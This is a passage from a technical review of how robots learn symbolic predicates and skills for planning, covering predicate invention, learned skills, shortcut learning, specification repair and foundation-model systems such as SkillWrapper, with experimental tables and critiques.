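where n is the plan's length, n* is the length of the demonstration, and ε is 0.00001. A plan of the same length as the demonstration is almost certain to count as workable, while a plan two steps shorter or longer gets a chance of about one in ten billion. The reasoning is that the demonstrations are close to the shortest possible, so a much shorter plan has probably overlooked something. A much longer one suggests that the planner may take a long time to reach a plan that works.

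The score for a set of predicates is the average, over all the demonstrated tasks, of

Σₖ P(plan k is the first to work) × tₖ + P(no plan works) × 100,000,

where tₖ is the number of situations the planner has examined by plan k, plus 1,000 for the time spent filling in details. Lower scores are better.

The search starts with only the goal predicates and repeatedly adds whichever candidate lowers the score most, until no candidate lowers it. In a block-stacking task, the robot first has only On and OnTable, and it plans to stack blocks that it hasn't picked up. The search adds a predicate that means "holding", but the robot still tries to pick up a block with another on top of it. The search then adds "nothing above", but the robot tries to pick up a second block while holding the first. After the search adds "hand empty", the plans work.

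The candidate predicates come from a grammar that people designed. It produces simple tests, such as whether a block's height is below some number, and combines them with "not" and "for all". Silver and colleagues used the 200 simplest candidates. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) removes the restriction to this grammar by training neural networks as predicates, and *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses large pretrained models.

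Silver and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments: covering targets with blocks along a line, stacking blocks, painting and storing objects, and assembling contraptions with tools. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that the robot solved within ten seconds, averaged over ten runs:

| Environment | Predicates chosen for fast planning | Hand-designed predicates | Predicates chosen for accurate prediction | Goal predicates only |
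|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.4 | 39.6 |
| Stacking | 98.4 | 98.6 | 19.0 | 3.2 |
| Painting | 100.0 | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tools | 96.8 | 100.0 | 26.2 | 0.0 |

The skills and demonstrations were the same throughout, so the differences come from the predicates. The automatic search did about as well as people but was slow. Learning took nearly three hours for the stacking task, compared with under two minutes when people supplied the predicates.

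According to Silver and colleagues, the accurate-prediction method did badly because it chose good predicates but too few of them. In the stacking task, On, OnTable and Holding were enough to predict every demonstrated step. The method counted only wrong predictions about demonstrated steps, and the demonstrations contained no failed attempts to pick up a covered block. Adding "nothing above" therefore wouldn't have reduced its error count, even though a robot needs that distinction to know when it can pick up a block. The 2018 procedure also records where skills can't start, so this comparison doesn't show that a vocabulary built to judge feasibility would perform as badly.

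### Two vocabularies for the same blocks

Block-stacking also gives an example of two vocabularies that make the same distinctions. The standard version of the problem, used in planning competitions, has a predicate Clear(x), which means nothing is on top of block x and the hand isn't holding it. In one experiment, the search by Silver and colleagues instead invented NothingAbove(x), which ignores whether the hand is holding the block.

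| Situation of block x | Clear(x) | NothingAbove(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Not held, nothing on top | true | true |
| Not held, another block on top | false | false |
| Held by the hand | false | true |

The two predicates disagree only about a held block. To pick up x, both operators require an empty hand, but the standard one also requires Clear(x) and the learned one requires NothingAbove(x). Both operators' requirements are met only in the first row, because the hand isn't empty in the third. The vocabularies also agree about stacking a held block on a different one. Both include Holding(x), so they can be translated into each other. Clear(x) is true when NothingAbove(x) is true and Holding(x) is false.

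The search also invented NotOnAnyBlock(x), which is true when x is on the table or in the hand. Again, the standard vocabulary can express this only by combining two predicates.

Silver and colleagues then rewrote standard competition problems with the learned predicates and gave both versions to the same planners. With 17 blocks, one planner took 560 seconds using the standard predicates and about 30 using the learned ones. With 36 blocks, another found no plan within two hours using the standard predicates but took 12.5 seconds using the learned ones.

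The reason lies in how these planners searched. They used A*, a search method that always continues from the situation with the lowest total of steps taken and estimated steps remaining. The estimate came from hAdd, which adds up the difficulty of each unmet condition as if the conditions were independent. With the standard predicates, hAdd sometimes underestimated the remaining work just before the robot picked up a block and overestimated it just afterwards, so A* spent a long time on alternatives before continuing with the right plan. Silver and colleagues found no underestimates with the learned predicates.

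People rarely combine A* with hAdd, and the learned predicates gave no such advantage with LMCut, the formula used in the main experiments. Changing this one planner setting also slightly changed the vocabulary the search chose, although the skills stayed the same. In the run that Silver and colleagues show, the LMCut vocabulary included "not holding" where the hAdd version had NotOnAnyBlock. *Inventing Relational State and Action Abstractions*, an earlier version of this work, calls the method "planner-aware" because the vocabulary depends on the planner.

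### Data and thresholds

Two agents with the same skills and the same method can still end up with different vocabularies if their experiences differ. In the crafting game, James and colleagues let their agent act at random for 20 episodes. One of the six object types it found was for objects that it could pick up but not use for crafting. The researchers explain that this type exists only because the agent never happened to see those objects used for crafting.

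The ten runs of the predicate search give some idea of how large such differences can be. In the stacking task, Silver and colleagues got six predicates in every run, including the two for goals. In the tool task, they got an average of 27.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4.

The clustering threshold also affects how many symbols the agent gets. James and colleagues sort a skill's end states in Minecraft with DBSCAN, which joins points into a group if they are closer together than a chosen distance. For the corridor robot with two stopping places at the door, at 7.80–8.00 m and 8.05–8.20 m, a threshold of 10 cm would produce one symbol and a threshold of 3 cm would produce two, given enough data.

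As long as the robot has no charger to dock with, both vocabularies give the right answers, and the only difference is that the one with two symbols is longer. The docking skill makes the second symbol necessary, but adding that skill wouldn't change the clustering result, because the method uses only the places where "go to door" ends. Someone would have to notice the problem and lower the threshold.

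### Is it only the encoding that varies?

Defenders of the 2015 claim can reply that these choices change how an agent encodes its distinctions, but not which distinctions it needs to tell whether a plan is feasible. An agent that wrongly treats two states as the same will misjudge some plan, no matter which symbols it uses.

The reply works well for Clear and NothingAbove, since each vocabulary translates into the other and both lead to the same verdicts. It also covers the corridor robot without a charger, whose extra symbol is harmless. In practice the encoding may still greatly affect planning speed, as it did in the problem with 36 blocks, but the argument is only about feasibility.

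Poor data and badly chosen thresholds are harder to dismiss as encoding. With a 10 cm threshold, the robot with the charger loses a distinction it needs. The skills still determine what it ought to distinguish, so the reply still works as a standard for judging vocabularies, but it doesn't predict which vocabulary the robot will learn.

The reply doesn't apply when the agent has to do more than judge feasibility. The robot that moves in half-metre steps needs to distinguish about twenty stretches of corridor for one purpose and to know its exact position for another. Goals are a borderline case. Konidaris and colleagues treat a goal as an extra skill, so the distinctions the goal requires become part of feasibility. On this view, the skills and goals together determine what the agent must distinguish, and people can give a robot new goals without changing what it can do.

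A vocabulary chosen for speed may even lead to operators that misrepresent which actions are feasible. In the target-covering task, the search by Silver and colleagues produced a predicate that means "this block is not on any target" and made it a precondition for picking up a block. The operator therefore excludes picking up a block that is on a target, which the robot can physically do but which is no use once the block is where it belongs. The learned predicates also rule out plans that leave blocks on targets meant for others, and together these exclusions made planning 7.5 times faster than with the hand-designed predicates. The goal predicate Covers already distinguishes blocks that are on targets from those that aren't, so the new predicate only lets the operator use that distinction to exclude feasible pickups.

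The tool task has the opposite problem: the vocabulary lacks a distinction needed to tell whether a plan is feasible. A screwdriver works only on screws of a similar shape, but the grammar can compare an object's shape only with a fixed number, not with another object's shape. The robot therefore can't tell from its predicates which screwdriver will fit. Instead, it tests up to 1,000 abstract plans per task in the simulator, and it solved 96.8% of the tasks this way. When Silver and colleagues let it test only the first abstract plan, it solved 42.8%.

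Silver and colleagues explain that earlier methods built symbols to replace detailed planning, while theirs are meant to guide it. The argument that skills determine the necessary distinctions applies to an agent that plans with its symbols alone. An agent that can also check a plan in detail before acting can leave out some of those distinctions, provided it has time to check and reject the plans that fail.

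## Learning skills from given concepts, and learning both together

A planner that can test its plans in a simulator also makes it practical to work in the opposite direction, starting with concepts and learning skills that fit them. Silver and Athalye's group at MIT took this approach because concepts are sometimes easier to get than skills. A programmer can write a test for whether a button is pressed in a line or two, but making a robot arm press it with a stick takes much more work.

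### Skills that fit given predicates

Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, describe their problem as the inverse of the one in *From Skills to Symbols*. In Stick Button, one of their four simulated environments, a robot has to press several buttons with its gripper, or with a stick if they are out of reach. It starts with predicates such as Grasped and Pressed, a simulator that predicts the result of every small movement, and recordings of solved tasks. Nobody tells it how many skills to learn or where one skill ends and the next begins. It works these out as follows:

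1. It cuts each recording wherever a predicate about contact changes, for example when the gripper closes on the stick.
2. It groups the pieces that change the same predicates in the same way, whichever particular objects they involve. Each group becomes a skill.
3. It writes an operator for each group. The effects are the changes that the pieces have in common, and the preconditions are the statements about the objects involved that were true at the start of every piece.
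4. It trains a neural network to imitate the recorded movements, given the current state and the detailed state in which the piece ended. This network is the skill's policy, and the end state is its subgoal.
5. It trains a sampler, which proposes new subgoals that fit the operator's effects.

The sampler is needed because one predicate covers many situations. Grasped is true whether the robot holds the stick near the bottom or higher up. With a low grip, the robot can reach distant buttons, but the stick's holder may be in the way. The right grip depends on what the robot has to do next, so the subgoal condition fails. Silver and colleagues drop the condition and let the planner choose how each skill should end, instead of splitting Grasped into several predicates.

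The corridor robot could do the same. When it gained the docking skill, which works only between 7.70 and 8.02 m, its symbol "at the door" had to split in two. It could instead keep the single symbol, covering 7.50 to 8.50 m, and let "go to door" accept a stopping point. The planner might first try 8.30 m in the simulator, where docking fails, and then 7.90 m, where it works. One symbol is enough because the planner looks for a suitable stopping point each time.

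The robot plans at two levels, as in *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*. It tries up to ten subgoals for each step of an abstract plan, and up to 1,000 abstract plans in the harder environments. In Stick Button, the robot has no predicate for whether a button is within reach, so it may first plan to press every button directly and consider using the stick only after that plan fails in simulation.

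The table shows the percentage of new tasks that the robot solved after 1,000 demonstrations, averaged over ten runs:

| Environment | Learned skills | Hand-designed skills | One network that imitates whole tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering targets with blocks | 99.4 | 98.8 | 4.6 |
| Opening doors to reach a room | 98.8 | 100.0 | 9.2 |
| Stick Button | 83.6 | 90.4 | 0.2 |
| Making and pouring coffee | 98.0 | 100.0 | 23.8 |

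The imitating network had the same demonstrations and predicates but no simulator, so its poor scores are weak evidence about the skills. Comparisons with reduced versions of the system are more useful. A version that tried only one subgoal per step did worse in all four environments. A version that tried only the first abstract plan failed in the coffee environment whenever the pot's handle was out of reach, because that plan never includes turning the pot. Another version replaced the upper-level planner with a neural network that picks the next skill. It did well with the blocks and the doors but badly in the other two environments, mainly because the test tasks there had more objects than the training tasks.

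Planning with the learned skills was slow, largely because the computer has to run the neural networks so many times. It took 52 seconds on average in Stick Button, compared with 0.2 seconds with the hand-designed skills.

The given concepts also affected which skills the robot learned. In Stick Button, it typically learned two skills for pressing a button with the gripper, one that starts above another button and one that starts in free space. The vocabulary includes predicates for being above a button, so the two cases have different effects and step 2 puts them in different groups. Without those predicates, the same recordings would have produced one skill.

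A coincidence can produce a skill in the same way. In a few recordings, the robot pressed one button with the stick while its gripper happened to be above another button. The grouping step made these presses a separate skill, whose effect the robot can hardly ever reproduce. The system normally discards skills that account for less than 1% of the pieces. When Silver and colleagues turned this filter off, the success rate in Stick Button fell from 83.6% to 23.8%.

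### New skills between old concepts

Liu, Li and Eysenbach (2025), in *SLAP*, also keep the concepts fixed, but their robot already has working skills, such as picking up and placing objects. The robot looks for faster ways to get from one symbolic situation to another. In one task, it must put a block on a spot occupied by a tower of obstacles. With its original skills, it moves the obstacles away one at a time. After training, it picks up the block first, slaps the tower aside, and puts the block down.

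The robot finds such shortcuts in the graph of symbolic situations that its planner already uses. Any pair of situations that no existing skill connects directly is a candidate. The robot first moves at random from the starting situation and drops the candidate if it reaches the target too rarely, since reinforcement learning needs some early successes. It then trains a separate policy for each remaining candidate, with a penalty for every time step until the robot reaches the target. The planner adds the trained shortcuts to the graph and looks for the shortest route.

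| Task | Time steps with the original skills | Time steps with shortcuts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one obstacle in two dimensions | 25.9 | 17.6 | 32% |
| Clearing a tower | 245.8 | 79.2 | 68% |
| Fetching an object from a full drawer | 352.1 | 165.8 | 53% |
| Tidying toys into a bin | 431.8 | 115.2 | 73% |

The robot solved every test task with and without the shortcuts. Four reinforcement-learning methods solved none of the last three tasks, although two of the methods could use the original skills. Training the shortcuts took six to nine hours for each of those three tasks.

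An agent can therefore learn many useful skills without gaining any new concepts, which contradicts Konidaris's 2015 statement if "a new representation" means a new vocabulary. This is partly by design, because Liu and colleagues train each shortcut to start in one named situation and end in another. The planner has to add a connection between the two situations but doesn't need a new name.

However, the old names don't fully describe when a shortcut works. A slap might clear the tower from one arm position and miss it from another, even if both positions count as "holding the block". The planner therefore runs each shortcut in the simulator for every new task and removes from the graph any that don't reach their target state in time. If the robot had to plan from its symbols alone, it would need a concept for the arm positions from which the slap works, or it would sometimes choose a plan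 that fails.

The simulator also captures side effects. In tests with more obstacles, the slapping policy received information about only some of them, but its movement affected the whole tower. An ordinary operator that listed changes only to the obstacles the policy had information about would imply that the others were still standing.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't divide the task differently from how the original skills divide it. If a half-collapsed tower turned out to be a useful intermediate stage, but no symbol distinguished it from other arrangements, the robot couldn't make it the target of a shortcut.

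### Working out which skill is missing

If a robot can't do a task, its concepts may help identify the skill it lacks. In *Automatic Encoding and Repair of Reactive High-Level Tasks with Learned Abstract Representations*, Pacheck, James and colleagues (2021) use the 2018 procedure to obtain symbols from existing skills, then use those symbols to describe new skills. In their main example, a two-armed robot has nine skills for moving three blocks around a table, and the procedure produces 19 symbols.

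A person uses these symbols to specify a task in linear temporal logic, a notation for requirements about what must always or eventually be true. In this example, the green block must go to location F when a switch is on and to location C when it is off, while the other two blocks swap places in a stack. A program then searches for a strategy that, under some stated assumptions, succeeds however the switch changes and whichever possible outcome each skill has.

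The robot can get the green block from C to F only by way of location B. When the researchers ruled out B, as if something were standing there, no strategy existed. A repair program then built candidate skills, each with the preconditions of an existing skill and a new combination of existing symbols as its effect. Six of the 62 candidates made the task possible, including one that moved the green block straight from C to F.

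Another suggestion would have left the block floating, with one coordinate from F and the other two from C. The procedure had made separate symbols for each coordinate because the skills don't always change all three together, so the repair program could combine the symbols freely. In a second example with glass vials, every skill changed both horizontal coordinates at once, so each symbol stood for a complete location.

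A second repair method adds an imaginary skill that can do anything and restricts it step by step. Across six impossible tasks, it took between 1 and 381 seconds, whereas the first method took from under three minutes to seven hours, when the researchers stopped it. But the second method's suggestions tended to be harder to interpret, and one was useless. It proposed changing the skill for setting out a green plate so that the skill did nothing. The specification required the robot to do its job only if that skill eventually worked, so the robot could meet the specification without doing its job.

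Both methods only describe where a skill should start and end. A person still has to decide whether the skill is physically possible and then program it. Pacheck and colleagues did this for the move from C to F, which made the blocks task possible.

They also tested what happens when a skill disappears. In one version, they removed the skill that moves the green block from C to B but kept all the symbols. In another, they removed that skill's data before the robot built its symbols, and the robot ended up with no symbol for the green block being at B. The table, the other skills and the rest of the data were the same, so this is direct, small-scale evidence that a learned vocabulary depends on the skills the robot has. The smaller vocabulary also limited the possible repairs. The first method found 68 possible skills with the full set of symbols and 17 with the reduced set, which could no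 longer describe a skill that ends with the green block at B.

### Learning both in one system

Silver and colleagues ask whether a robot that starts with neither skills nor a full set of concepts should learn the skills or the concepts first, which they call a "chicken-or-the-egg question". They tried learning the concepts first in the block-covering environment. The robot had 1,000 demonstrations and only the predicate needed to state its goals. It found more predicates using the search described earlier, which favours fast planning, and then used them to learn skills. It solved 99.2% of new tasks, compared with 99.4% when people supplied all the predicates, but learning took 82 minutes instead of six. The researchers call these results very preliminary, and the robot didn't revise its predicates after learning the skills.

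AgentOWL goes back and forth between skills and a model of what they do. Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, tested it in three Atari games and in a simulation of a robot stacking blocks. The agent receives a description of the objects in the scene and a list of goals, usually in order of difficulty. Each goal is a yes-or-no test, such as whether the player is touching a particular ladder. These tests make up the agent's entire planning vocabulary:

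f(s) = (g₁(s), g₂(s), g₃(s), …),

where s is the detailed state and each g is one of the goal tests. For each goal, the agent learns a skill that makes the test come out true, and it can use earlier skills as steps in later ones.

To learn the next skill, the agent first practises in its model, which predicts the tests that will be true after each skill it already has. This gives it a rough policy to guide its exploration in the real game. It relies on that policy less and less as it learns from actual results, because the model may be wrong. It then updates the model with the new data. If it makes no progress, it uses a large language model to choose a stepping stone from the goals it can already reach, and starts a new skill that leads from there to the target.

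The model consists of short programs written by the language model, each predicting one kind of effect, and the agent learns how much weight to give each program. The agent starts by assuming that a skill for one goal usually leaves the other tests unchanged. This is a softer version of the PDDL rule that anything an operator doesn't list stays the same.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues count a skill as mastered when it succeeds in at least half of its last 100 attempts. By that measure, AgentOWL had mastered more skills than the other methods at most stages of training, although some simpler methods were ahead early on. Each learning curve averages only three runs. In a separate test, the researchers trained agents to stack a red block on a green one in 15 starting layouts, then tested them on a sixteenth. AgentOWL succeeded in all 100 attempts by combining a skill for lifting the red block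 with a skill for placing it. A standard agent without such skills succeeded in 73.

The goal tests stay the same throughout, so the agent doesn't invent concepts. As it learns, its set of skills and its predictions about them change. While a low-level skill is still improving, the agent trains any higher-level skill that uses it on results that will soon be out of date. AgentOWL therefore ignores attempts that involve a skill that is neither reliable nor well practised. Without this precaution, it generally learned more slowly or mastered fewer skills.

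Planning several skills ahead also requires an assumption much like the subgoal condition. The model takes a detailed state as input but predicts only test results. To predict what the second skill in a plan will do, the agent therefore picks a state it has seen before that has the predicted test results. This is exact only if the tests capture everything that affects what the later skill will do. For example, a test for whether the player is touching a ladder gives the same result at the top and the bottom. If the next skill works only from the top, the agent may pick a state where the player is at the wrong end.

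*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026), which presents research done between 2018 and 2021, uses another kind of given concept. These concepts are "outcomes", features of the environment that matter for reward and mean the same thing in every task. The agent describes its situation by predicting outcomes, and it learns skills from demonstrations using these descriptions. Because the descriptions don't refer to a particular task, the agent can reuse the skills in other tasks. Vereecken and colleagues report that this speeds up learning considerably in tasks the agent hasn't seen.

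### Dependence and order of learning

In these systems, an agent can have a concept before it has the related skill. The Stick Button robot, for example, had the predicate Pressed before it could press anything. This refutes the claim that skills determine concepts, if the claim means that an agent must have its skills first.

The argument about feasibility concerns whether a vocabulary gives the right answer about every plan, for a given set of skills. It applies equally whether the skills or the vocabulary came first. Vereecken and colleagues give an example in which two states are merged into one concept, although the same action leads to different places from each. No matter who merged the states or when, nobody can write a correct rule for that action in terms of the merged concept, because the result depends on which of the two states the agent is really in.

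An agent can therefore fix a mismatch between its skills and its concepts by splitting the concept or retraining the skill. The MIT system and SLAP leave some mismatches in place and find the resulting failures by simulation, which makes planning slower. In Stick Button, reachability determines which plans work, even though the robot has no predicate for it.

Some adequate vocabulary always exists for a fixed set of skills, because the agent could in principle keep every detail of the state, although that vocabulary may be far too large to be useful. A fixed set of concepts, however, may have no skills that fit it. For example, the learned symbols described the result of putting a block down in mid-air, which no robot hand can do. This difference supports Konidaris's reason for starting with skills.

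People may also have chosen the given concepts in these experiments partly with certain skills in mind. A designer who includes HandEmpty in a vocabulary presumably expects the robot to pick things up. For the Atari games, Piriyakulkij and colleagues chose the goals and ordered them by hand so that easier ones would lead to harder ones. They therefore decided much of what the agent's skills would be before it had learned any. For the block-stacking task, they had a language model write the list of goals from a description of the scene.

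## Concepts proposed by foundation models and tested by skills

A language model can also supply concepts one at a time, as a robot's experience shows that it needs them. In *From Skills to Symbols*, the symbols came entirely from sensor data, and people worked out afterwards what each one meant. A foundation model, a large model pretrained on text or on text and images, already links ordinary words to how things look. From a picture of a kitchen, it can suggest predicates such as "the patty is on the stove". It could suggest hundreds of others too, and the picture doesn't show which ones matter to a particular robot. The robot can find out by running its skills, because a skill may work in one kitchen scene and fail in another.

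*SkillWrapper* (first released in November 2025 and since revised), by a group that includes Konidaris, turned this idea into a working system. Its robot starts with a list of named skills, such as Pick, and a list of objects sorted into types, such as things it can cut, but no predicates, operators or practice tasks. It can't inspect how its skills work, but after each run it learns whether the skill succeeded.

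### From a failed skill to a new predicate

The robot repeats these steps:

1. It asks the foundation model (GPT-5 in the experiments) for five sequences of at least fifteen skills, and chooses one.
2. It runs the sequence and records an image before and after each skill, along with whether the skill succeeded.
3. It searches its records for a success and a failure of the same skill that its current predicates can't tell apart. It then asks the foundation model to compare images from the two runs and propose one new predicate that separates them.
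4. It tests the candidate on its records. The foundation model judges where the candidate is true, and the robot relearns its operators with the candidate included. It keeps the candidate if these operators fit the records well enough.
5. When it has dealt with the pairs it found, it relearns all its operators and returns to step 1.

Suppose the robot puts lettuce on a patty, but later fails to put a bun on the same patty. If its only predicate is Holding, the two situations look the same, since it was holding the right item both times. The foundation model can detect from the images that the patty was bare the first time and covered the second, so it might propose the predicate "nothing is on top of x". The robot then checks whether this predicate also fits all its other stacking attempts.

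The robot needs both successes and failures, so it scores each proposed sequence by how close the predicted share of successes comes to a target, such as one half. A second score favours pairs of consecutive skills that the robot has rarely tried, because one skill may enable or prevent the next. The robot discards any sequence that another one beats on both scores and picks at random from the rest.

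The robot writes operators much as the Stick Button robot did, by grouping successful runs with the same effects and keeping the preconditions they share. If it picks up a bottle and an apple from a table, and later a bottle from somewhere else, it writes two operators for picking up, only one of which makes "on the table" false.

The test in step 4 is lenient. In the simulated kitchen, a candidate passed if the relearned operators correctly classified more than 60% of the recorded runs, and on the real robots the threshold was 50%. These thresholds allow for some misread images. But the published pseudocode scores the whole set of operators together, so a useless predicate can presumably pass when the existing operators are already good. One robot ended up with both "lid off" and "closed" as predicates for the same jar.

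### Two conditions for inventing a predicate

The search in step 3 uses two exact conditions. Write I for the states from which a skill succeeds, and Φ for the states from which the current operators predict that it will. The first condition holds if the robot has run the same skill from two states s and t such that

s ∈ I and t ∉ I, but s ∈ Φ and t ∈ Φ.

The operators predicted success both times and were wrong once. An operator without predicates has no preconditions and predicts success everywhere, so one success and one failure are enough to start the process. If a skill succeeds when the operators predicted failure, the robot doesn't need a new predicate. It adds the run to its records and relearns the operators, which either loosens the preconditions or creates another operator.

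The second condition concerns effects. Write Δ(s, s′) for the list of predicates that changed during a run, with slots in place of particular objects. The condition holds if one run of a skill succeeded and another failed, but

Δ(s, s′) = Δ(t, t′).

This happens when the vocabulary has no predicate for what the skill achieves. For example, a robot with no predicate for "there is peanut butter on the bread" would record no change whether or not it succeeded in spreading the peanut butter.

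### What the guarantees cover

*SkillWrapper* proves that once the robot has resolved every pair that meets either condition, its operators agree with every recorded run. This follows almost directly from the conditions, since any disagreement would produce another such pair. The proof doesn't guarantee that the foundation model will find a predicate to resolve each pair.

Another result is that if the operators are right about every state, including states the robot has never visited, then every plan they allow will work, and they allow a plan whenever one exists. The proof does not cover plans that reach a situation where two operators for the same skill both apply and predict different effects.

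To connect the two results, the researchers show that the operators' average error shrinks towards zero as the robot collects data. After K rounds of exploration, the probability that the error exceeds ε is at most

|H| × e^(−Kε),

where |H| is the number of different models the robot could have learned. The proof assumes that skills never involve chance, that the robot can see everything relevant, and that the foundation model always judges predicates correctly. It also averages the error over the states the robot visits while exploring, so the operators could still be wrong elsewhere.

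The limit is far too loose to be useful in practice, because |H| is enormous. One of the robot experiments had five objects and produced six predicates with at most two slots each. With those numbers, the paper's formula gives up to 3^150 possible operators per skill, and the robot would need more than 10^70 rounds for the guarantee to be meaningful, but it had only three. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

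### Results in a simulated kitchen

The researchers tested SkillWrapper in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where a robot can pick, place, stack, cut and cook. For each problem, the robot gets one image of the starting scene and one of the goal. The foundation model translates both into predicates, and an ordinary planner proposes up to ten plans. There were 20 easy problems that take at most seven steps, 20 hard ones that take up to fifteen, and 10 impossible ones, where the right answer is that no plan exists. The table gives the percentage that each method got right:

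| Method | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators written by an expert | 81 | 58 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper without the two scores for choosing sequences | 76 | 24 | 80 |
| The simulator's own predicates, with no new ones | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| Foundation model chooses every action itself | 46 | 14 | 20 |
| Foundation model invents predicates without skill contrasts | 23 | 2 | 63 |
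| SkillWrapper with randomly chosen skills | 4 | 0 | 100 |

SkillWrapper came close to the expert on easy problems but not on hard ones. The researchers trace some of its failures to a single unnecessary predicate, "on the cutting board", which split the records into groups so small that SkillWrapper learned coincidences as preconditions. The robot that explored at random got every impossible problem right because it could hardly plan anything, so the last column means little by itself.

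The simulator's designers chose its built-in predicates to describe every possible scene without ambiguity, and in this comparison the robot always knew which ones were true. It still planned to pull items out from the bottom of a stack, because there was no predicate for "nothing on top". The robot knew what was stacked on what, but an operator of this kind only lists separate statements, so it presumably couldn't express "no object is on x" without a predicate for it. An agent can therefore have a vocabulary that distinguishes all the right states and still be unable to write correct preconditions.

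The paper prints one of the learned vocabularies, which has nine predicates, next to the expert's, which has eight. Judging by their names and definitions, eight of the nine correspond to the expert's, and the extra one means "on the stove". The match isn't exact, because an object stops being "free" in the expert's operators when the robot picks it up, while the learned "top surface clear" stays true for a held object. Clear and NothingAbove differ in the same way in the block-stacking experiments, and again both versions let the robot stack things correctly.

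### Results on real robots

In the first of two robot experiments, a single arm explored three small settings, each containing only some of five objects (a mug, a teapot, a plate, a bowl and a sponge). The researchers then tested the model with all five. SkillWrapper solved 77% of the problems from the small settings, compared with 67% for the expert's operators and 27% for the foundation model without skill contrasts. With five problems and three runs, its lead over the expert is one or two trials. The paper's exact figure, 76.7%, isn't a possible result of fifteen trials, so it probably contains a small error. With all five objects, SkillWrapper needed an average of 4.0 attempts per problem, compared with 5.3 for the expert's operators.

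SkillWrapper correctly rejected only 67% of the impossible problems on this robot, down from a perfect score in simulation. The expert's operators did worse, at 47%. The version without skill contrasts did better, at 87%, but only because its operators had so many needless preconditions that they ruled out most plans, including valid ones.

The main difficulty was perception. In a separate check of this robot's predicates, GPT-5 judged "gripper empty" and "holding" correctly only 60% of the time, apparently because the sponge was nearly the same colour as the background. It judged the other four predicates correctly every time. A few mistakes are enough to ruin a plan. Each scene had eleven statements to judge, so a model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would read the whole scene correctly only 57% of the time. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes.

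The second robot had two arms and worked with a jar of peanut butter, a knife and a slice of bread. It couldn't put the jar down after picking it up, or pick up the knife again after dropping it, so one bad choice could end an attempt. Over five rounds of exploration with 15 skill executions each, 75 in total, SkillWrapper improved until it outperformed all the other methods in the comparison. The Treasure Game agent of Konidaris and colleagues used 4,000 skill executions, although it had a larger world to learn and no prior knowledge of it.

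Its operators still included coincidental preconditions. The one for spreading peanut butter required the robot to be holding the jar in its left hand, because the robot had no way to let go of the jar and so had never spread any without holding it.

### Why most predicates come from preconditions

The researchers observe that most new predicates arise from the first condition, because a robot usually needs to represent an effect only if another skill depends on it. "Lid off" matters because the robot can scoop peanut butter only from an open jar. No other skill depends on whether the bread has peanut butter on it, so that predicate had to come from the second condition.

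This fits the argument about feasibility. However, SkillWrapper has no goals while it learns, so it can't treat goals as imaginary final skills, as Konidaris and colleagues did. The second condition makes up for this by giving the robot a word for what each skill is supposed to achieve, in case someone later asks for that result.

The observation is weak evidence, however, because the paper gives no counts and the published pseudocode resolves all of a skill's precondition problems before it checks for effect problems. Some predicates could satisfy both conditions, and these would all count as coming from preconditions.

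The first condition also removes a limitation of the 2018 procedure. That procedure made symbols only from the effects of skills, so the robot with the six bulbs had no symbol for "off". SkillWrapper could compare a successful attempt to light the first bulb with a failed one and pick out the second bulb directly. Its instructions allow a new predicate to mention only the objects that the skill acts on, so the predicate would have to describe the first bulb, for example as "next to an unlit bulb".

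### Other ways to divide the work

UniPred, the method in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, has a language model propose how a predicate behaves before the system learns to recognise it. Suppose a robot has to put toys in a box and then wipe the table. The language model might propose a predicate that becomes false when the robot picks a toy up from the table. The system uses this proposal to label the demonstrations, true before each pick and false afterwards, and trains a neural network to predict the labels from what the robot senses. If the network can't predict them, probably nothing in the scene changes in the proposed way. The system reports the training error to the language model, which makes another proposal.

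UniPred then chooses among the resulting predicates by estimating how well the robot can plan with them, as *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* does. It handles statements about groups of objects, such as "no toys on the table," separately. The robot can wipe the table only when this statement is true, but picking up a toy makes it true only if that toy is the last one there. UniPred therefore leaves the statement out of the operators' effects and computes it from OnTable(x) for each toy. The same method might have fixed the simulator's kitchen predicates, which lacked "nothing on top."

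Some changes don't come directly from a skill. *ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a kettle that heats up by itself while the robot chops vegetables. An ordinary operator can't describe this, because it assumes that a skill's effects all happen at once and that nothing else changes. Their system describes each process by the conditions that start it, the conditions that must hold throughout, its effect, how reliably the effect occurs, and a probability distribution over the delay. The robot can then plan to wait or to do something useful in the meantime.

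It starts with some basic predicates, descriptions of its own skills and one or two demonstrations. A language model proposes further predicates as short programs, which can put questions about the camera image to a model that understands pictures. The robot adds these predicates one at a time, looking for a set Ψ that gives a high value of

P(records | processes learned with Ψ) × P(processes) × P(Ψ).

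The first factor rewards predicates that help explain what happened, and the other two favour simple processes and a small vocabulary. Choosing predicates for accurate prediction worked badly in the block-stacking experiments. The robot in *ExoPredicator* may avoid this problem because it keeps acting on its current model and learns from plans that go wrong, such as one that spills water. Liang and colleagues report that in five simulated tabletop environments, the robot planned quickly in new tasks with more objects and outperformed a range of other methods.

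Two other systems are closely related. According to *SkillWrapper*, Pix2Pred, by Athalye and colleagues, uses a foundation model to propose candidate predicates and selects among them with a step-by-step search. VisualPredicator, an earlier system by Liang's group, has a foundation model write predicates as Python programs. Both systems start with a set of training tasks and the predicates needed to state goals.

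| System | Starts with | Where candidates come from | What decides which ones stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SkillWrapper* | Named skills and typed objects | Foundation model compares a success with a failure | Fit with where skills succeeded and failed |
| UniPred | Goal predicates, predicates for fixed properties, demonstrations | Language model guesses how skills change a predicate, and a neural network learns to recognise it | Estimated planning performance |
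| ExoPredicator | Basic predicates, descriptions of skills, one or two demonstrations | Language model writes programs | How well and how simply the model explains the records |
| Pix2Pred | Goal predicates and training tasks | Foundation model fills a pool | Step-by-step search |
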